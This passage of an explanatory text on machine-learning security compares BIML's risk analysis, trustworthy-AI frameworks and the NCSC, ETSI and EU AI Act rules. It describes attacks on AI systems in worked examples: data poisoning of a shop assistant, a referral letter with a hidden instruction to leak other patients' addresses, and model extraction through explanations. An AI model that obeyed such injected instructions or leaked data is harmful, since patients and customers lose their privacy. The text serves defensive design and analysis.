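| Use community resources | Open design, in part | Validate public datasets and models before using them |

Four principles have no counterpart in the 1975 list: securing the weakest link, defence in depth, privacy and reluctance to trust. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed privacy but explicitly left it outside their paper's scope. The advice on community resources is also largely new, because open design lets outsiders examine a system, while McGraw and colleagues mostly worry about what engineers import from outsiders.

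The BIML list omits complete mediation, separation of privilege, psychological acceptability, work factor and compromise recording, though some of their content appears elsewhere in the document. For example, the explanation of defence in depth describes a bank vault that only two people together can open, which is separation of privilege. The recommended controls include logging queries and making it harder to extract data from a model.

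BIML's omission of complete mediation is harder to excuse. Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation the primary underpinning of a protection system, because strict permissions are useless if a request can reach the data without being checked against them. An engineer who followed all ten BIML principles could define careful permissions for a model and still forget to check them on a rarely used access route, such as a maintenance tool.

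McGraw and colleagues date the original principles to 1972 in the introduction and again near the end, but the correct year is 1975, as listed in their own references.

### How an architectural risk analysis works

Principles tell engineers what to aim for, but not which parts of a system need attention. An architectural risk analysis is a way to find those parts. The approach of McGraw and colleagues amounts to six steps:

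1. Divide the system into components and draw how information flows between them.
2. Match each component of the generic model to a part of the real system.
3. Work through the known risks for each component and decide which ones apply.
4. Look for risks that arise only when the components work together.
5. Rank the risks by how serious they are.
6. Choose controls for the most serious ones, and continue until the remaining risk is acceptable.

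Four of the nine components in their generic model are processes, and the other five are things, such as datasets. To show how the matching works, they apply the model to Google's translation system. The raw data include Wikipedia articles and news sites, dataset assembly turns them into pairs of sentences, and the outputs are sentences in the target language.

The document lists 79 risks rather than 78, because two risks of the inference algorithm have the same number. Ten of the 79 belong to the system as a whole, and 28, about 35%, belong to the three data components. McGraw later estimated that data account for at least 60% of the risk, so he must consider those risks more serious than the others or be counting data problems in other components too.

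The top ten are:

1. adversarial examples
2. data poisoning
3. manipulation of a model that learns during use
4. attacks passed on through a reused base model
5. leaks of confidential training data
6. untrustworthy data sources
7. results that nobody can reproduce
8. overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples
9. errors in how data are encoded
10. tampering with outputs

Some of these risks can arise without an attacker. McGraw and colleagues include ordinary engineering failures because they think an unreliable system cannot be secure, and because attackers can exploit such failures. They chose the ten risks by judgement and give no scores, so the order is a starting point for discussion.

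In January 2024, the institute published a second analysis, this one of large language models. It adapts the original 78 risks and identifies 81, according to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *BIML Results*. Of these, 23 (28%) lie inside the foundation model, the large general-purpose model that other developers build on. Dark Reading (2024) reports that users usually know little about how a provider collected and cleaned its training data, and that developers themselves can only check the data superficially because there is so much of it.

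In an interview with Farrow, McGraw said the most important risk is that language models publish errors on the internet and later models learn from them. The top ten risks also include datasets too large to check, poisoned data, manipulated prompts and the use of language models for unsuitable jobs. He was scathing about attempts to secure models by having people attack them: "You cannot pen test your way to security." Testers can find flaws but can't show that none remain. Design doesn't remove the need for testing, though, because many of the defences in the previous section looked sound until someone attacked them properly.

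A company that builds on a foundation model can't do much about the 23 risks inside it. TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* quotes McGraw as saying that further training only hides these risks more, without removing them. He wants regulators to make developers disclose what went into a model, much as food companies list ingredients. Disclosure would help buyers avoid models with obviously bad ingredients, but McGraw told Farrow that it wouldn't explain how a model works.

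### A worked example: a customer-support assistant

Suppose an online household appliance shop further trains a foundation model on 200,000 past support tickets to create an assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up orders. The table matches the shop's system to the nine components and applies one BIML risk to each.

| Component | Risks listed | In the shop's system | A risk to examine |
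|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 13 | Past tickets, with customers' messages and staff replies | The model may reveal names, addresses or card numbers |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | Scripts that clean the tickets | An attacker who knows the spam filter writes tickets that pass it |
| Datasets | 7 | Training, validation and test sets | Near-identical tickets in the training and test sets inflate the score |
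| Learning algorithm | 11 | Further training of the foundation model | An insider changes a training setting unnoticed |
| Evaluation | 7 | Scoring of answers to test tickets | The test set has too few refund disputes |
| Inputs | 5 | Customers' chat messages | An outsider controls the whole input |
| Model | 5 | The trained model | The foundation model contains hidden behaviour |
| Inference algorithm | 6 | Software that generates replies | Someone changes the setting that controls how random the replies are |
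| Outputs | 7 | Replies on the customer's screen | An attacker alters replies on the way to the customer |
| Whole system | 10 | The assistant, order database and staff | Staff trust fluent answers and stop checking them |

Some of the most useful findings come from following data through the system rather than looking at each row separately. If the cleaning scripts leave in a card number that a customer once typed into a ticket, the model may memorise it during training, and another customer may later be able to extract it. Unlike restricting access to the ticket archive, replacing card numbers during dataset assembly addresses this risk. Checking the assistant's replies for anything that looks like a card number would provide a second protection.

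Poisoning is harder here because only staff write the replies, even though anyone can open a ticket. Attackers have to get staff to write the replies they want the model to learn. For example, a group could repeatedly persuade staff to refund a particular kettle without a receipt. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. If the group obtains 300 such refunds, it controls only 0.15% of all tickets, but if just 1,000 tickets concern that kettle, it controls 30% of the training data on that subject.

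The assistant can also corrupt its own training data, because its replies enter the ticket archive once it is running. If it states the wrong return period and nobody corrects the answer, the next version will learn the mistake as though staff had written it. The shop can prevent this by labeling the assistant's replies and leaving them out of future training.

The shop then must decide what to fix first. McGraw and colleagues recommend starting with the most serious risk instead of the easiest one, but give no figures. Suppose the shop estimates a 2% yearly chance of a card-data leak that would cost $5 million, and a 90% chance of errors about return periods that would cost $20,000. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 and $18,000, so the leak comes first. If the true chance of a leak is a tenth of that estimate, its expected loss falls to $10,000 and the order reverses. The shop may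 have no reliable way to tell which estimate is right.

The 2020 analysis barely covers prompt injection, so an engineer who worked through the list mechanically could easily miss it. The engineer would see from the list that strangers control the chat messages and that the order database is worth protecting, but would still have to ask what a message could make the assistant do with the database.

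### Where the principles conflict or give no answer

Defence in depth conflicts with simplicity because each added protection makes the system more complex. McGraw and colleagues call balancing the two "a tricky task" but offer no rule for doing it. A protection is worth adding only if it removes more risk than its own flaws introduce. As a rough example, suppose attackers have a 10% yearly chance of breaking into a system. A new protection halves that to 5%, but flaws in its code give attackers a separate 3% chance. The overall chance is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%, so the protection is worth adding. If its flaws give attackers a 6% chance instead, the overall chance is 10.7%, higher than without the protection.

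This favours simple protections, even when the system around them is complicated. The shop could add a short program that checks whether an order belongs to the signed-in customer, or use a second language model to judge whether each lookup seems reasonable. Both add a layer, but an engineer can read the whole program in a few minutes, and no one can inspect the second model that way.

Papernot points out that letting several models vote can improve security or privacy in machine learning, whereas running several different operating systems on one network adds complexity that generally harms it. The principle of simplicity doesn't distinguish helpful additions from harmful ones.

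Confidence scores create a conflict between usefulness and secrecy. A doctor can look more closely at a scan when the model is only 55% confident. But if a small change to the input lowers the score from 99% to 80%, an attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped and can continue in the same direction. Attackers can also use a model's errors to work out confidential details of its training data. McGraw and colleagues therefore say that systems should generally avoid sending low-confidence results to untrusted users, but they concede that systems without scores are much harder to use correctly.

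The shop can partly avoid the conflict by showing the scores only to staff, since customers just need an answer or a transfer to a person. An attacker still learns from each transfer that the assistant's confidence fell below the threshold, but this reveals less than an exact score, and the shop can limit how many attempts each account gets. A hospital has fewer options because doctors need the scores, and an attacker may have stolen a doctor's password. The hospital can't tell from the principles whether the benefit to patients justifies the risk.

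Keeping records can conflict with privacy. McGraw and colleagues recommend logging queries to detect people who are extracting data, but warn that a log of everything can be a serious privacy risk. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days, an attacker who spreads the queries over three months may escape notice. But if it keeps them for a year, anyone who steals the logs gets a year of customers' messages. The shop can't work out how long to keep its logs from the principle "promote privacy".

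McGraw and colleagues reconcile securing the weakest link with defence in depth by asking whether the protections overlap. The two principles may seem to conflict because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, while layers can be stronger together than separately. The protections on the shop's ticket archive and its chat assistant don't overlap, since an attacker who wants customers' addresses can go through either one, so improving the stronger of the two achieves little. A message filter overlaps with an ownership check on the order database because an attack through the chat has to get past both.

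### Why a second layer adds less than it seems to

McGraw and colleagues ask for "diverse" defences, and Smith defines defence in depth as a set of independent security layers. Independence matters a great deal to the result. For two layers, A and B:

chance of passing both = chance of passing A × chance of passing B after passing A

If two layers of defense each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 10% of attacks get past the first and 10% of those get past the second, so 1% get through. If every attack that defeats the first layer also defeats the second, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing.

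| Attacks past A that also get past B | Attacks that get through both | Out of 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
| 50% | 5% | 50 |
| 100% (the same attacks defeat both) | 10% | 100 |

The result can also be better than 1% if attacks that defeat one layer usually fail against the other. But developers shouldn't expect this from two models. Papernot observed that different models share many of their mistakes, which suggests that two filters built on similar models will often miss the same attacks. This is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' finding that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Five layers that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one in 100,000 if they were independent, but one in ten if they had identical blind spots.

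Adaptive attacks can also create the overlap. Two filters may look nearly independent when tested on a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker who knows about both will look for a message that gets past both.

Layers are more likely to be independent if they work in different ways. In the shop, a filter might check the wording of each message, while the order database releases only the signed-in customer's orders. An attacker may get past the filter by rewording a message, but that doesn't change who is signed in. Both layers could still fail together, for example if one administrator account controls both and an attacker steals its password.

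Developers can measure the overlap by collecting the attacks that defeat one layer and running them against the other. If 100 of 1,000 test attacks get past the filter and 40 of those also get past the second layer, the combined rate is 4%, rather than the 1% expected if the layers failed independently. If none of the 100 gets past the second layer, that layer could still miss about 3% of such attacks, for a combined rate of 0.3%. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test, so testers also need to design some attacks to defeat both layers at once.

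## The broad trustworthy-AI frameworks and the place of security in them

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their principles for engineers, as did McGraw and colleagues. Since 2019, governments and expert groups have also published broader principles, which list the properties that people should be able to expect of an AI system. They call a system with these properties trustworthy. Security is one of the properties, and others include fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability.

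These texts include European Union guidelines, a recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a risk management framework from NIST.

### Who wrote the frameworks and whom they bind

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 as an independent body. In April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft, the group presented guidelines that define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The group divided this definition into seven requirements. Its *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published in July 2020, turned them into questions that organisations can ask about their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of an earlier version, according to the European Commission's web page announcing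 the list, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

ALTAI binds nobody. Organisations may leave out questions or add their own, and the group gives no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. (The EU AI Act, which does bind companies, is a separate law.)

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) grew out of four meetings of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and elsewhere. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI, and five recommendations for governments. It isn't legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, and its 2026 edition lists no later revision. The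 OECD reports that the EU, the United States, the Council of Europe and the United Nations use the definition in their own rules or guidance.

The third text is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US Congress directed NIST to write. It is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size or industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and four functions for managing risk. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, and applies throughout. The other three apply to particular systems. "Map" means identifying the context and its risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means acting on them.

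| | EU guidelines and ALTAI | OECD principles | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Human control and oversight; robustness, including safety and security; privacy and sound handling of data; transparency; fairness and respect for diversity; benefit to society and the environment; accountability | Growth and well-being for all; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democracy, with fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; security, safety and robustness; accountability | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, with control of harmful bias |
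| Main readers | Organisations that develop, deploy, buy or use AI | Governments, and everyone who develops or operates AI | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI |
| Legal force | None | None, but a political commitment by governments | None |
| Place of security | Part of one requirement | Part of one principle | One characteristic, shared with resilience |

NIST is revising its framework. According to a notice on the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The order doesn't mention security. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in a March presentation, and the work was still in progress in August. In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced that the agency was also planning a version for operators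 of critical infrastructure.

### What they say about security

The OECD's wording is the shortest. AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. It also moved the text on risk management to the accountability principle, so a developer who reads only the security principle will miss the instruction to manage risks in every phase of a system's life.

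ALTAI is more specific. Its part on resistance to attack has six main questions, which amount to the following:

1. Could faults, attacks or misuse make the system cause serious harm?
2. Does it have a cybersecurity certificate, or comply with particular security standards?
3. How exposed is it to attacks, such as data poisoning, evasion and model inversion?
4. What have the developers done to protect it over its lifetime?
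5. Have testers tried to break into it?
6. Do users know how long they will receive security updates?

The third question mistakenly describes model inversion as working out a model's parameters, which is a way of stealing the model. The glossary at the back describes it as working out information about the training data, which is a way of exposing the people in that data. A hospital that relied on the question alone could check that nobody can copy its model, tick the item, and never test whether the model reveals patients' records.

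NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) discusses security at more length. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. Security includes resilience, which is the ability to return to normal after something unexpected and harmful, as well as avoiding, resisting and responding to attacks. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections that "prevent unauthorized access and use".

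This definition suits conventional computer security better than an AI agent. Anyone can email a company, and the company's agent is allowed to read the email and use its other tools. A prompt injection can therefore succeed without a stolen password or any other unauthorised access. The words "and use" could cover the attack, but only if the developers have worked out which uses are authorised.

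NIST also places robustness under "valid and reliable", separately from security, and defines it as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". A model can do well on unusual inputs that arise by chance but badly on inputs an attacker chooses, so good robustness results in this sense are not evidence of security.

### What a developer could do with the wording

Imagine a clinic that is building an agent to read referral letters from other doctors, look up patients' records and draft replies.

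Because the OECD principle covers foreseeable misuse, the clinic's managers could reject the developers' excuse that a malicious letter falls outside the agent's intended purpose. They could also insist on a way to switch the agent off. But they couldn't use the principle to decide whether the agent is secure enough to launch. If five in every 1,000 malicious letters succeed in testing, one manager may call the risk unreasonable and another may not, and the principle gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

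ALTAI would give the developers a list of tasks, such as commissioning a penetration test, looking for an applicable certificate and setting an end date for security updates. An outsider could check all three, but the list doesn't specify how thorough the work must be. The clinic could answer "yes" to the fifth question whether one tester spent an afternoon trying ten published attacks or a team spent a month on adaptive attacks. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had original test results that would have supported a confident "yes".

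None of the six questions covers whether the agent has more access than it needs. But some other questions in the list are useful for security. One is about a "stop button", and another is about whether the system's own operation could invalidate its training data. The appliance shop in the previous section would have needed the second question to notice that its assistant was learning from its own errors.

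The NIST framework would help the clinic organise the work. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and recommends that different people build and verify a model. It also warns that a model's developer may assess risk differently from the organisation using it, or may not disclose how it assessed risk. This warning applies to a clinic building on another company's foundation model.

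NIST's framework deliberately doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. Suppose a clinic estimates a 2% yearly chance that its AI agent leaks records. If the clinic's limit is 1%, it has to add protection. A second clinic with the same agent and a limit of 5% can launch it unchanged, and both have followed the framework. NIST leaves the limit open because acceptable risk depends on the setting and trying to eliminate all risk can waste resources. This is sensible for a document that applies equally to hospitals and music apps, but it means a patient learns little about the safety of their records from knowing that a clinic uses the framework.

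The 2% estimate may be unreliable too. NIST acknowledges that experts haven't agreed on sound ways to measure AI risk, that organisations can game or oversimplify their measurements, and that laboratory results may differ from results in real use.

### Two meanings of "principle"

In these frameworks, a principle is usually a value that people should respect, such as privacy, whereas in the security literature it is a rule for designing a system, such as least privilege. Because both are called principles, an organisation can easily mistake adopting the first kind for progress on the second.

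Two clinics could agree that patients' privacy matters and still build very different agents. The first gives its agent an account that can open all 40,000 patient records and instructs the model never to disclose one patient's details to another patient's doctor. The second gives its agent a new credential for each letter. The credential opens only the record of the patient the letter concerns, and staff confirm who that patient is before the agent starts.

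An attacker then sends both clinics a referral letter with a hidden instruction to include the addresses of 50 other patients in the reply. At the first clinic, the result depends on whether the model detects the malicious instruction. At the second, the model may be fooled just as easily, but the records server blocks access to the other 50 files. The attacker might still get something from the one open record, so the second design limits the damage without preventing the attack.

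Both clinics could truthfully tell an assessor that they value privacy and have taken measures to protect it. Valuing privacy gave them a reason to prevent the leak, but not a method. To prevent it, the first clinic's engineers would have to ask which parts of the system can release a record, who might misuse those parts and what access each task requires. More discussion of privacy as a value wouldn't answer these design questions. Guidance written specifically for AI security, including guidance from national security agencies, addresses them more directly.

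A secure system can also be unfair. The second clinic could restrict credentials just as carefully for an agent that decides who gets an appointment first and consistently puts disabled patients last. Least privilege would keep outsiders from tampering with the ranking, but the ranking would still be unfair. NIST calls "highly secure but unfair systems" undesirable.

Values and design rules also change for different reasons. Governments can revise a list of values whenever their priorities change. In 2024 the OECD added misinformation to its principles, and a year later the White House told NIST to remove the subject from its framework. Engineers revise a design rule when systems that follow it turn out to be easy to attack or too hard to use.

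### Too many principles and too little enforcement

Critics were already complaining about lists of AI principles when these three came out. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, collected 84 documents and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73. They grouped security with safety and the avoidance of harm, and that group appeared in 60. Documents that used the same word still differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it.

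All three frameworks include security, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, and NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's. A developer who has worked through one will recognise most of the next. Their agreement on these properties doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. The OECD calls its principles complementary and says they should be considered as a whole, while NIST acknowledges that analysis can show that a trade-off exists but not how to resolve it.

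Mittelstadt (2019) made a deeper criticism in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but he argued that medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim and a duty to put the patient first
- a long professional history with established norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional ways to hold people to account

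Without these, two companies can sign the same statement and carry on as before. Two small studies of practitioners give the criticism some support. Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a checklist for fairness in AI with 48 practitioners, who said existing efforts were improvised and depended on individuals pushing for them. They thought a checklist could help if it fitted into a team's normal work. Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that organisations often acted only under outside pressure, such as critical news coverage. Both studies concern fairness and responsible AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about security.

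Like ethical principles, the security principle of least privilege isn't binding unless a law, a contract or an employer requires it. But once engineers implement it as a restricted credential, the server enforces it on every request, whether or not the person making the request knows the principle. Fairness and human oversight can seldom be reduced to a check that a server can make, so they depend more on people, and the lack of institutions to enforce them matters more.

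Defenders of broad frameworks can fairly reply that security rules leave out much of what goes wrong with AI. The clinic's agent might write worse letters for patients whose records are in another language, or doctors might come to rely on its drafts and stop reading them. Neither problem involves an attacker, so a penetration tester would have no reason to look for it. ALTAI includes questions about both unfair bias and over-reliance. NIST adds that a system whose predictions are balanced between groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

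The frameworks also help determine who has to act. Under the OECD's accountability principle, developers and operators are accountable for a system according to their roles, keep records that let others trace its decisions, and cooperate with suppliers. This also helps with security. If a foundation model turns out to contain hidden behaviour, least privilege would limit the damage, but the clinic also needs to have agreed beforehand who will investigate, who will pay and who can take the agent offline.

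The reply is a persuasive defence of broad frameworks, but it doesn't address Mittelstadt's point about enforcement. An organisation that names a responsible manager because a voluntary document recommends it can also quietly leave the post empty. The assignment of responsibility is much firmer if, for example, a hospital will buy only systems whose suppliers accept those duties in the contract.

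### When explanations help attackers

All three frameworks include some form of explanation as a property of trustworthy AI. People who have been refused a loan, for example, need to know why before they can challenge the decision. But an explanation also reveals something about the model to anyone who can request one, including an attacker.

A simple credit model shows how much it can reveal. Let the model score an applicant by adding up *d* facts, such as income and existing debts, each multiplied by a weight:

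*h*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

To copy the model, an attacker has to find the *d* weights and the constant *b*. If the bank returns only exact scores, each application gives the attacker one equation, so copying a model with 50 facts takes 51 well-chosen applications. If the bank also explains each decision by listing how strongly every fact affects the score, a single application reveals all 50 weights, and the attacker can then calculate *b* from the score.

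Real models are more complicated, but explanations can still help an attacker copy them. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli and colleagues (2019) proved that an attacker can recover a simple neural network from explanations that show how small changes to an input would affect the output. The number of queries needed doesn't grow with the number of facts in the input. In their experiments, copying a model from its explanations took far fewer queries than copying it from its predictions.

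Explanations can also expose people in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed that an attacker can use the output of some common explanation methods to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the model learned only from patients with a certain illness, a person's presence in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Explaining a decision by showing similar past cases is riskier still, because the explanation may consist of actual training records.

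A third kind of explanation tells people what they would have to change to get a different decision, such as having $2,000 less debt to get a loan approved. This helps honest applicants, but it also helps thieves. A thief who learns that a blocked payment would have gone through if it were below $900 can send $899 instead.

The OECD calls for plain information about how a system reached its result only "where feasible and useful", which leaves room for a compromise. A bank could give customers the two or three main reasons for a decision and reserve the full explanation for an auditor. It could also limit how many explanations each account receives, although an attacker may open several accounts. Under this compromise, honest customers can't tell whether the bank has left out the reason that mattered.

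NIST advises organisations to resolve such conflicts according to the values at stake, in a transparent and justifiable way. On that basis, a lender has good grounds to explain a refusal in some detail, because most applicants apply only a few times and may need to correct a mistake in their records. A bank has better grounds to say less about its fraud detector's decisions and have staff review complaints, because fraudsters will probe the detector every day and use any hint to evade it.

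## Principles and rules written for AI security

Governments have also published guidance that deals only with the security of AI systems. Some of this guidance began as general advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and became a European Standard a little over three years later. The standard gives numbered instructions to particular people, but following them is still voluntary.

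### From advice to a European Standard

The NCSC first published principles for machine learning in August 2022. The current edition of its *Machine learning principles* contains 15, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. For each one, the NCSC gives goals, reasons and suggested ways to carry it out. It tells readers that the principles are not a checklist and that some won't apply to them.

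The NCSC accepts, as McGraw and colleagues did, that nobody can guarantee complete security. It therefore asks designers to work out what would happen to the whole system if the model failed. They should also know how they would notice a sudden rise in errors, since they can't rely on the model to detect its own errors. The NCSC also asks them to consider adding fixed rules outside the model. For example, the clinic in the previous section could add a rule that holds back any draft reply containing the address of a patient other than the one in the referral letter.

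One of the 15 principles, "minimise an adversary's knowledge", is in tension with open design. If a company announces which open model it has adapted, an attacker can develop attacks on that model and try them on the company's version. Papernot thought secrecy offered little protection. The two positions are compatible if the company treats secrecy as an extra obstacle and builds a system that would stay secure if its details were disclosed. The NCSC asks only for a balanced judgement about what to publish.

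The principles don't specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers now use it to train many of the models behind AI agents, so this gap matters more than it did in 2022.

In November 2023 the NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from other countries. The guidelines are for providers of AI systems, including companies that build on someone else's model. The UK government then drafted a voluntary code based on the guidelines and asked for comments in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80% of the 123 responses supported the plan, and that support for the 12 proposed principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government added a thirteenth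 principle, on disposing of data and models, before publishing the final version.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses the vocabulary of technical standards, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company breaks no law by ignoring the code. But if it tells customers that it follows the code and doesn't meet one of the requirements, it is making a false claim that somebody can check.

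The government submitted the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three European standards organisations that the EU recognises. The resulting technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025), keeps the code's 13 principles and nearly all of its wording, including an apparent mistake. Both texts define "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means "indirectly affected".

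ETSI then made the specification a full European Standard, EN 304 223, after consulting the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. The 2025 specification listed 21 outside documents, from NIST's risk framework to a Cisco policy, as necessary for applying it. In the European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), such documents are only background reading and are not needed for conformity, which should make auditors' work easier.

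| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC principles | First edition August 2022 | Advice |
| International guidelines | November 2023 | Advice, and the basis of the UK code |
| UK code | January 2025 | Voluntary |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | April 2025 | Voluntary specification, since upgraded to EN 304 223 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Voluntary European Standard |

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies do not have to follow the standard.

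The UK code may now lag behind ETSI's standard. On the page for its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government promised to update the code to mirror the standard. In its note *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the technology industry association techUK expected this "soon". The government's page still showed no update in May 2026.

### One principle, nine provisions

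Principle 2 in both the code and the ETSI specification is to design the AI system "for security as well as functionality and performance". On its own, the principle is as hard to audit as least privilege. ETSI divides it into nine provisions and assigns most of them to developers (who create or adapt a model or system), system operators (who run it) and data custodians (who control the data it uses).

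| Provision | Who acts | What they do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer or operator | Before creating the system, document the need for it, its security risks and ways to reduce them | Shall |
| 1.1 | Developer's organisation | Include its own data custodian in discussions of what data the system needs | Shall |
| 2 | Developers and operators | Ensure that the system can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Shall |
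| 3 | Developers | Keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts | Shall |
| 4 | Developer or operator | Assess the AI risks of any external component | Shall |
| 5 | Data custodians | Ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data | Shall |
| 5.1 | Organisations | Encourage staff to report security risks | Should |
| 6 | Developers and operators | Grant only the permissions on other systems that the AI system needs, and assess their risks | Shall |
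| 7 | Developer or operator | Investigate an external provider | Shall |
| 7, continued | Developer or operator | Ensure that the provider follows the standard | Should |

The government moved from "should" to "shall" when it wrote the code. The NCSC had phrased its principles as advice, with goals and measures to consider. ETSI kept the code's choice of "shall" or "should" for all nine provisions, so becoming a standard gave them more authority but did not make them stricter.

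One organisation can have several roles. If the clinic builds its agent on a foundation model, the company that made the model is a developer, and the clinic is both a developer and the operator. Whoever controls the patients' records is a data custodian. Provision 6 applies to the clinic too, so the clinic can't leave the agent's permissions to the model's maker.

Provision 6 restates least privilege and is the easiest of the nine to test. An inspector can list the agent's permissions and ask which task needs each one. But the wording sets no limit on how long access lasts. The clinic could argue that its agent needs access to all 40,000 records because next week's letter might concern any patient. An inspector could reply that the agent needs only the record for the letter it is handling today. Both readings fit "required for functionality", but an attacker could reach every patient's file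 under the first and only one under the second. BIML's version of least privilege also limits access to the minimum time, which would have settled the argument.

Provision 2 has the opposite problem of demanding more than anyone can deliver. It says a developer "shall ensure" that the system can withstand attacks, but specifies no threat model or acceptable attack success rate. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, no developer whose agent relies on the model's own judgement could honestly promise this. ETSI concedes under Principle 3 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after controls are applied. An assessor would have to either take provision 2 literally and fail almost every agent, or invent a threshold.

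Of the specification's 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". The recommendations cluster in places where a security engineer might have wanted requirements:

- Human responsibility: four of five provisions are recommendations, including the one on building in human oversight.
- Testing: four of six are recommendations. Developers and operators must test a system, but they only should use independent testers.
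- Monitoring: three of four are recommendations. Operators must keep logs, but they only should analyse them.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for choosing job applicants, systems for assessing people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that summarises a company's e-mail may not count as high-risk, however much access it has.

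Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs later become inputs.

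On cybersecurity, the system has to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The measures must, where appropriate, address five kinds of attack or weakness:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a pre-trained component
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
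- flaws in the model

The list doesn't include prompt injection by name. Like the NCSC, a lawyer could reasonably class it as an input designed to make the model err, and the general duty to resist outsiders may also cover it. But a provider that checks only the listed items could miss the attack that matters most for agents. An engineer using BIML's 2020 list could miss it too.

These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

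A supporting standard matters because "appropriate" is vague. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. In 2023, the Commission asked two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has been drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. In May 2026, ETSI's *A world first* (2026) still said the committee's standards "will underpin" the Act.

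A provider could use EN 304 223 to organise its work and as evidence of good practice, but it would still have to show separately that its system meets Article 15 of the EU AI Act. ETSI says the standard is "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions and has mapped the two texts to each other, but Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no related EU directive or regulation.

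### NIST's profile and control overlays

The United States has instead adapted general cybersecurity documents to AI. NIST's risk management framework leaves most technical detail to other texts, and two projects are meant to supply some of it.

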